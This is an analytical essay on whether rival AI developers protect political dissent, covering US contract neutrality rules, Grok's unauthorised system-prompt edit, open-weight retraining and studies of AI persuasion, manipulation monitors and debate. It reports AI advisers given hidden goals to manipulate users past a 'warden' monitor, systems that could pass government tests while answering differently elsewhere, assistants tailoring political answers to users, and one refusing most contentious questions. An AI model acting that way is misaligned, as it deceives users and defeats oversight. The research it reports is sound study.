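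Under the contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an AI system's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The supplier tests the system on questions that the government defines or approves. If officials find systematic bias, the supplier must correct it at its own expense, and officials can withhold payment if it does not.

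Montesinos needed staff to transcribe broadcasts around the clock to check that the channels kept their bargains. An agency can use a program to ask an AI system thousands of questions in an afternoon. This makes political conditions much cheaper to enforce, though a developer could build a system that passes the test and answers differently elsewhere.

The clause does not require a system to defend the government. If the jailings in the schoolteacher's town are illegal, a truthful system should tell her so. But an official could decide that "the governor is breaking the law" disadvantages a viewpoint, and the supplier would have to either dispute that decision or soften the answer. A developer might soften such answers in advance, since it can't know which ones an official will object to.

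The companies have had some success in resisting these conditions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, proposed a much harsher clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". The agency dropped the reference in June after companies objected. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the version issued in September mostly replaces the neutrality rules with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

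Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label some content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company because of it.

These conditions apply to what agencies buy, not to what the teacher uses at home. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) points out that the government buys so much that its terms could affect the whole industry. A developer that wants to maintain only one model might adjust it for everyone. Or it could give agencies a version with special instructions and leave the public version unchanged, which would be cheaper than retraining. The political tests described earlier can't show which has happened, because they didn't compare each model with a version from before the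 order.

The GSA clause also requires suppliers to tell American agencies whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Each government therefore has a motive to expose the other's influence, much as rival bishops did. This would help the public more if suppliers had to disclose these changes publicly rather than just to the agency buying the model.

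### Changing one answer overnight

Owners can steer political answers without any government asking them to. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompts.

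A newspaper owner who wants to change how the paper covers the governor needs the cooperation of editors and reporters, who may resign or leak the instruction. With Grok, one edit changed what the system told people all over the world. Users noticed quickly because the replies were absurd, but they would probably have taken much longer if Grok had only become a little more respectful towards one politician.

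Published prompts help outsiders check for this, but a developer can also steer a model in post-training, which leaves no single sentence for outsiders to find. For example, Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish results cannot show whether anyone at xAI intended Grok's unusual answers.

### Are AI companies a divided elite?

AI companies quarrel with each other and with the government, sometimes with serious consequences. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose because it wanted to keep its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and the GSA ended Anthropic's government-wide agreement (ExecutiveGov, *GSA Issues Draft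 AI Contract Terms*, 2026).

The GSA's March draft would have imposed similar terms on every supplier. It would have barred systems from refusing government tasks because of their developers' own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026). The agency later withdrew the demand for a licence covering any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's refusal is the closest parallel in these disputes to the Chilean cardinal's. Anthropic had many private customers, and it turned down a powerful government and stayed in business. But the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not what Claude tells the public, so it is weak evidence that a developer would keep a political answer that a government disliked.

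It also shows how competition can help a government, since having another supplier available made it easier to punish Anthropic. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it contained similar limits.

A government needs every important developer to cooperate if it wants to keep AI systems silent on a subject, but it needs only one to build a tool for surveillance or propaganda. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing to build such a tool. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With more developers, the government would find it harder to silence them all but easier to find one willing to build the tool.

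The companies have also put money into opposing political causes. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have backed Leading the Future, which campaigns against what it sees as excessive regulation. This is a split over a subject on which AI companies might be expected to agree. It gives each side a reason to publicise what the other does about AI, but not to publicise unrelated information such as the names of the governor's prisoners.

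They have also disagreed about how fast to develop AI. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Later that month Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

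Developers can coordinate on safety without making their models agree on politics. Two developers can use the same auditor to check whether their models could help someone attack a power station, and those models can still contradict each other about the jailings. A joint slowdown would not by itself make the systems more alike either. The accord would affect pluralism if the auditors, or the officials who oversee them, also began to review political answers.

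The soft-liners O'Donnell and Schmitter describe allowed dissent because they needed allies outside the regime. AI companies sometimes need public support against the government or each other, but they all also need electricity, chips and building permits. They resemble Geddes's party factions, which compete over who gets what while depending on the same regime. A company may fight hard over a contract but quietly comply with a request about how its AI answers a political question when that answer earns it nothing.

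### Would fear of losing users protect dissenters?

Gill argues that Catholic bishops defended the poor because they feared losing them to the Protestants. Competition would similarly lead AI developers to defend dissenters only if the developers feared losing them more than losing everyone else.

Suppose 5 percent of an assistant's users dislike the governor enough to leave if it defends him, and 15 percent like him enough to leave if it criticises him. A developer that has to give everyone the same answer will lose fewer users by defending him. The bishops' situation was different because the poor were a large part of their church. Competition helps dissenters in this way only when there are many of them, or when the governor's supporters do not care much what the assistant tells people.

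A developer that can vary its assistant's answers doesn't have to choose between a governor's critics and his supporters, because it can flatter both. A cardinal could not have denounced his country's generals in poor parishes and praised them in rich ones for long, because people would have compared sermons. An assistant's users see only their own conversations, so they are less likely to notice that others get different answers.

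The Princeton study and the Dartmouth and Stanford research suggest that, at least on elections, competition currently rewards caution more than political flattery. But a cautious assistant won't help a dissenter much either.

A developer's fear of losing users should protect dissenters better when they want the same thing as everyone else. Most people, including those who admire the governor, would dislike having their conversations handed to the police. A developer known for keeping conversations private could therefore gain ordinary customers and protect the teacher without taking her side. This protection depends on the law, because a developer cannot win customers by refusing a secret order it must obey.

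### Open-weight models as the unbought channel

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can bribe them all or change every copy overnight by giving the developer an order. Bribery fails for the same reason in Besley and Prat's model of the media when n, the number of outlets, is too large.

The developer can still shape the model before release, but others can undo some of that work. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored subjects and collected some 40,000 prompts in several languages. It said the new version answered these questions without losing its reasoning ability. Anyone who can download a model's weights, including a government,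 could use the same method to turn an honest model into one that produces propaganda.

American purchasing rules are less strict for some open models. Vought does not require agencies to apply the neutrality terms to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though he tells them to check such models before use. The GSA also exempts open models from some of the foreign-control terms that suppliers must pass on, but only if the developer publishes the code and training data as well as the weights.

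Running a model privately takes some skill and a suitable computer, and the strongest open models need far more computing power than most people own. People can rent that power from a cloud company, but the government can put pressure on the company. It can also block the websites that distribute the weights, which will not erase existing copies but will keep most people from getting one. Channel N's reach was similarly limited because most Peruvians could not afford its monthly fee.

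The channel's small audience was enough because it had a video that the other channels could not ignore for long. A downloaded model has no such evidence. It was trained before the governor's latest arrests, so it cannot name the prisoners without a connection to current sources. It could explain the law to the teacher, help her write a leaflet, or translate a foreign report that the local assistants leave out. But someone would still have to get the list of names out of the prison, as someone in Peru got the video out of Montesinos's office.

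## Do people hear more than one AI system, and does a second one help?

Rival AI systems could contradict each other about the governor every day without helping the schoolteacher's town, if each of her neighbours consults only one of them. Consulting two helps only if the neighbour notices the contradiction and takes it seriously.

### Who asks a chatbot about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 13 percent use them for news, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterms. Two-fifths of that group, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. A larger share of the group, 71 percent,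 wanted to check things they had heard elsewhere, so they were using the chatbot as a second source.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in a year, but only 1 percent of people call AI their main source. Most of the growth was in Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette (2026) reports no growth in Britain or the United States.

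In Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, one of the more common uses of chatbots was to check whether a news source is reliable. Where the local newspapers all support the government, one foreign chatbot might add more variety than a tenth chatbot would in a country with a free press.

Some people hear from an AI system without choosing one. According to Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots.

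### One assistant each

In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44 percent of adults say they ever use ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 percent, but only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two at least occasionally.

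Regular use is much more concentrated. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by the app analytics company Apptopia, counted Americans as users of an app only if they opened it at least five times in a month. In the second quarter of 2026, 86 percent of these users regularly used only one chatbot app, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more. The count covers only phone apps, so it would miss someone who uses ChatGPT on her phone and Copilot at work.

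Apptopia suggests that most people don't need a second app because the systems are so similar. If that is right, similarity makes a second opinion less informative and gives people less reason to look for one. People who try another app seldom give up the old one. Apptopia followed four groups of users who downloaded a competitor's chatbot, and three of the groups then spent more time in their original app than before. The fourth group, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT.

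If the 8 percent of adults who ask chatbots about the elections were as likely as other users to have two apps, only about one adult in 90 would both ask about the elections and have two apps, and fewer still would put the same question to both systems. The real share may be higher, because people interested in politics may also make more effort to compare answers. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University advises voters to ask several models the same question and, if one answers differently, to ask why. But NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT alone.

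A few people who compare systems could still inform everyone else if some of them are journalists, or if they find something others can't ignore, as Channel N did in Peru.

### How rivals can serve separate publics

Suppose half the town uses an assistant that calls the jailings lawful, and the other half uses one that calls them illegal. A researcher comparing the two would find that they disagree completely, but almost nobody in the town hears both answers. The developer of the assistant that defends the governor loses no users over its answer, because the people who might leave don't know what the other assistant says. Competition then does little to make either system more careful.

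It is unclear whether people are dividing up in this way, but they can often tell which way a chatbot leans. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), most participants correctly recognised whether a fact-checking bot was on the left or the right. Sorting could also reinforce itself. If conservatives mostly use one assistant and liberals another, and each developer trains on its own users' ratings, the assistants' politics will move further apart and each will attract still more of the same users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates this process using survey data.

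Recent figures suggest that Grok is not gaining a separate audience, though it is the system most likely to have one because it often differs most from its competitors on politics. Apptopia found that Grok's daily American users had fallen by 28 percent since April, and that a growing share of its users also used ChatGPT and Claude.

One system can also create separate audiences by giving different people different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. It did this on gun control even when the user had revealed no view on guns. Claude refused to answer most users on contentious topics. It engaged more with conservatives but did not accommodate them. The systems mostly did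 not accommodate users on climate change and Nazism, though Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

Even a single popular chatbot might push two groups apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, liberal commenters on one platform moved further left and conservative commenters moved further right. Comments that showed signs of AI help reinforced the views of people on the same side and softened disagreement with the other side. Other things changed in those months, so ChatGPT may not account for the whole shift.

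### A human dissenter against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that tested AI systems against increasingly skilled human persuaders. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or AI persuader, typically for about a quarter of an hour. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

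| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

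In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

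The schoolteacher would probably lose if she had to compete for her neighbour's opinion with an AI assistant defending the governor. The AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and she could not answer that many from memory. She could get help from an AI system of her own, if one would argue her side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for may gain power. This is a good reason to want several developers, since a dissenter needs only one whose model will help her.

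The experiment is a poor guide to that contest, though, for several reasons. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, which ordinary assistants don't usually set out to do. Each conversation had only one persuader, so no listener heard an AI and a human argue against each other. The human persuaders were also strangers, while the teacher's neighbours know her and know that she could lose her job for speaking. Her willingness to take that risk is evidence that she is sincere, and an AI system can't offer comparable evidence.

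The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed listeners again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Any lasting advantage may therefore go to whoever talks to people most often, and an assistant that someone consults every day has more opportunities to persuade them than a canvasser who calls once.

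### When every model moves people the same way

It is not necessarily bad if several systems all push people in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the influence of AI systems with that of deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the same survey before and after.

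Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour from four earlier polls. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, without instructing the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

People who discussed the proposals changed their answers by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, with no reliable differences between them. This may be because they all supplied much the same facts as the experts in the polls. If so, a more unusual seventh model could have made the influence worse.

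However, the test could have missed smaller differences between models, because each model discussed each of the 12 topics with only about 43 people on average. It could also have missed a uniform push towards trusting AI, because the comparison with the polls relied on a correlation across proposals, which stays the same if every model pushes every answer up by an extra half a point. Such a push would matter because half of the topics concerned chatbots. The test also included no topic about whether to obey a government.

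The AI conversations also did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery might be the reason, though they did not test this. Participants in a deliberative poll have to talk to people who disagree with them, and an assistant that supplies the same facts does not replace those people.

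### One dissenter in the room

The classic evidence that a second voice can help people resist a majority comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In experiments he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), a student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other members were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 students who faced a group gave the wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their judgements on those rounds, although about a quarter of them never agreed with the group's wrong answers.

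When Asch had one other member of the group answer correctly, students gave in to the majority only a quarter as often. Even when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, the students' errors fell to 9 percent. An AI system that disagrees with everyone else might therefore help someone doubt the majority, even if its own opinions are foolish.

The benefit largely disappeared when the partner switched sides. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the students' errors immediately rose to about the level of students who had never had a partner. When he left the room for an appointment instead, their errors rose less. If AI partners have the same effect, a dissenter could be more discouraged by an assistant that starts defending the governor after its instructions change than by one that the government blocks.

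But Asch's partner was a person who spoke in front of the group. A chatbot can tell the teacher privately that her reasoning is sound, but she will still be the only person at the meeting defending it. The townspeople also cannot look inside the prison the way Asch's students could look at the lines.

### A second model that reads along

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model that watches for manipulation. This "warden" reads a person's conversation with an AI system and can privately warn them after each message, but it cannot block anything.

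In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a programming assistant, which business plan to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. It succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden cut the success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three scenarios and by 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the reduction could have been due to chance.

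The warden also raised false alarms about honest advisers. In the hiring scenario, for instance, it flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. With a warden present, people followed an honest adviser to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If a share p of all conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes only when

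35 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 20 percent. If one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, then in 10,000 conversations the warden prevents about 35 bad decisions and spoils about 850 good ones. This exaggerates the harm, because some of the "spoiled" decisions were reasonable. People who refused access to a whole folder often offered to share particular files instead. Being misled about an emergency decree is also much worse than picking a slightly worse investment. Still, a warden that reads every conversation would have to be considerably more accurate than this one, or people would have to save it for important decisions.

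Both models in the human experiment were Google's, so the experiment doesn't show what a rival developer's system would add. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which other models played the users. In some of these, they tested small wardens from seven model families against manipulators from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and every warden reduced manipulation. When all the models came from one family, manipulators succeeded 34.7 percent of the time with no warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one, and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. A small independent warden could therefore be useful even if only large companies can build the leading systems.

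An ordinary second assistant does much less than a warden because it can't see the first conversation or interrupt it, so the user must already suspect something and ask. But a government would be tempted to control a warden. The governor could require one that warns people whenever an assistant calls the jailings illegal.

### Two AI systems arguing before a person

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the AI debaters could read and quote from it. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without help.

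Earlier experiments had failed to show that debate helped judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counterarguments. The judges did about as well without the arguments and counterarguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, covers topics closer to politics. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong side. Their judgements were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisers. On the COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15 points, but sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong, improved by only about 5.

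Most persuasion studies involve one persuader and one listener, as Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. In their own experiments, two AI advocates argued difficult court cases before AI judges. In the debates with human judges, the questions had known answers and the researchers made sure everyone heard both sides. None of these experiments had people hear two AI persuaders argue for and against obeying a government.

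### What advice cannot replace

Churches that sheltered dissenters gave them much more than a second opinion. Chile's Vicariate of Solidarity, for example, had lawyers and the support of an archbishop.

The American civil rights movement relied on churches in a similar way. *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), by the sociologist Aldon Morris, describes black churches in the South as places where people could meet and raise money under leaders whom white employers could not dismiss, because their congregations paid them. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, people held mass meetings in churches, and church-owned station wagons helped carry them to work. An AI system could have planned the routes, but people would still have had to provide the cars and drive them past the police.

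People also take risks for reasons other than having better information. Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) compared 720 people who took part in Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, with 239 who withdrew after the organisers had accepted them. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but the participants belonged to more organisations, had more experience of activism, and had closer ties to other volunteers.

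An assistant could persuade a thousand townspeople, one at a time, that the jailings are wrong, and all of them might stay at home because none knows about the others. Its developer could estimate from their conversations how many people object, and publish the number without names. The teacher would then know how widespread the objection is, which she cannot learn from her neighbours, but the police could use the same conversation records to identify the people who object.
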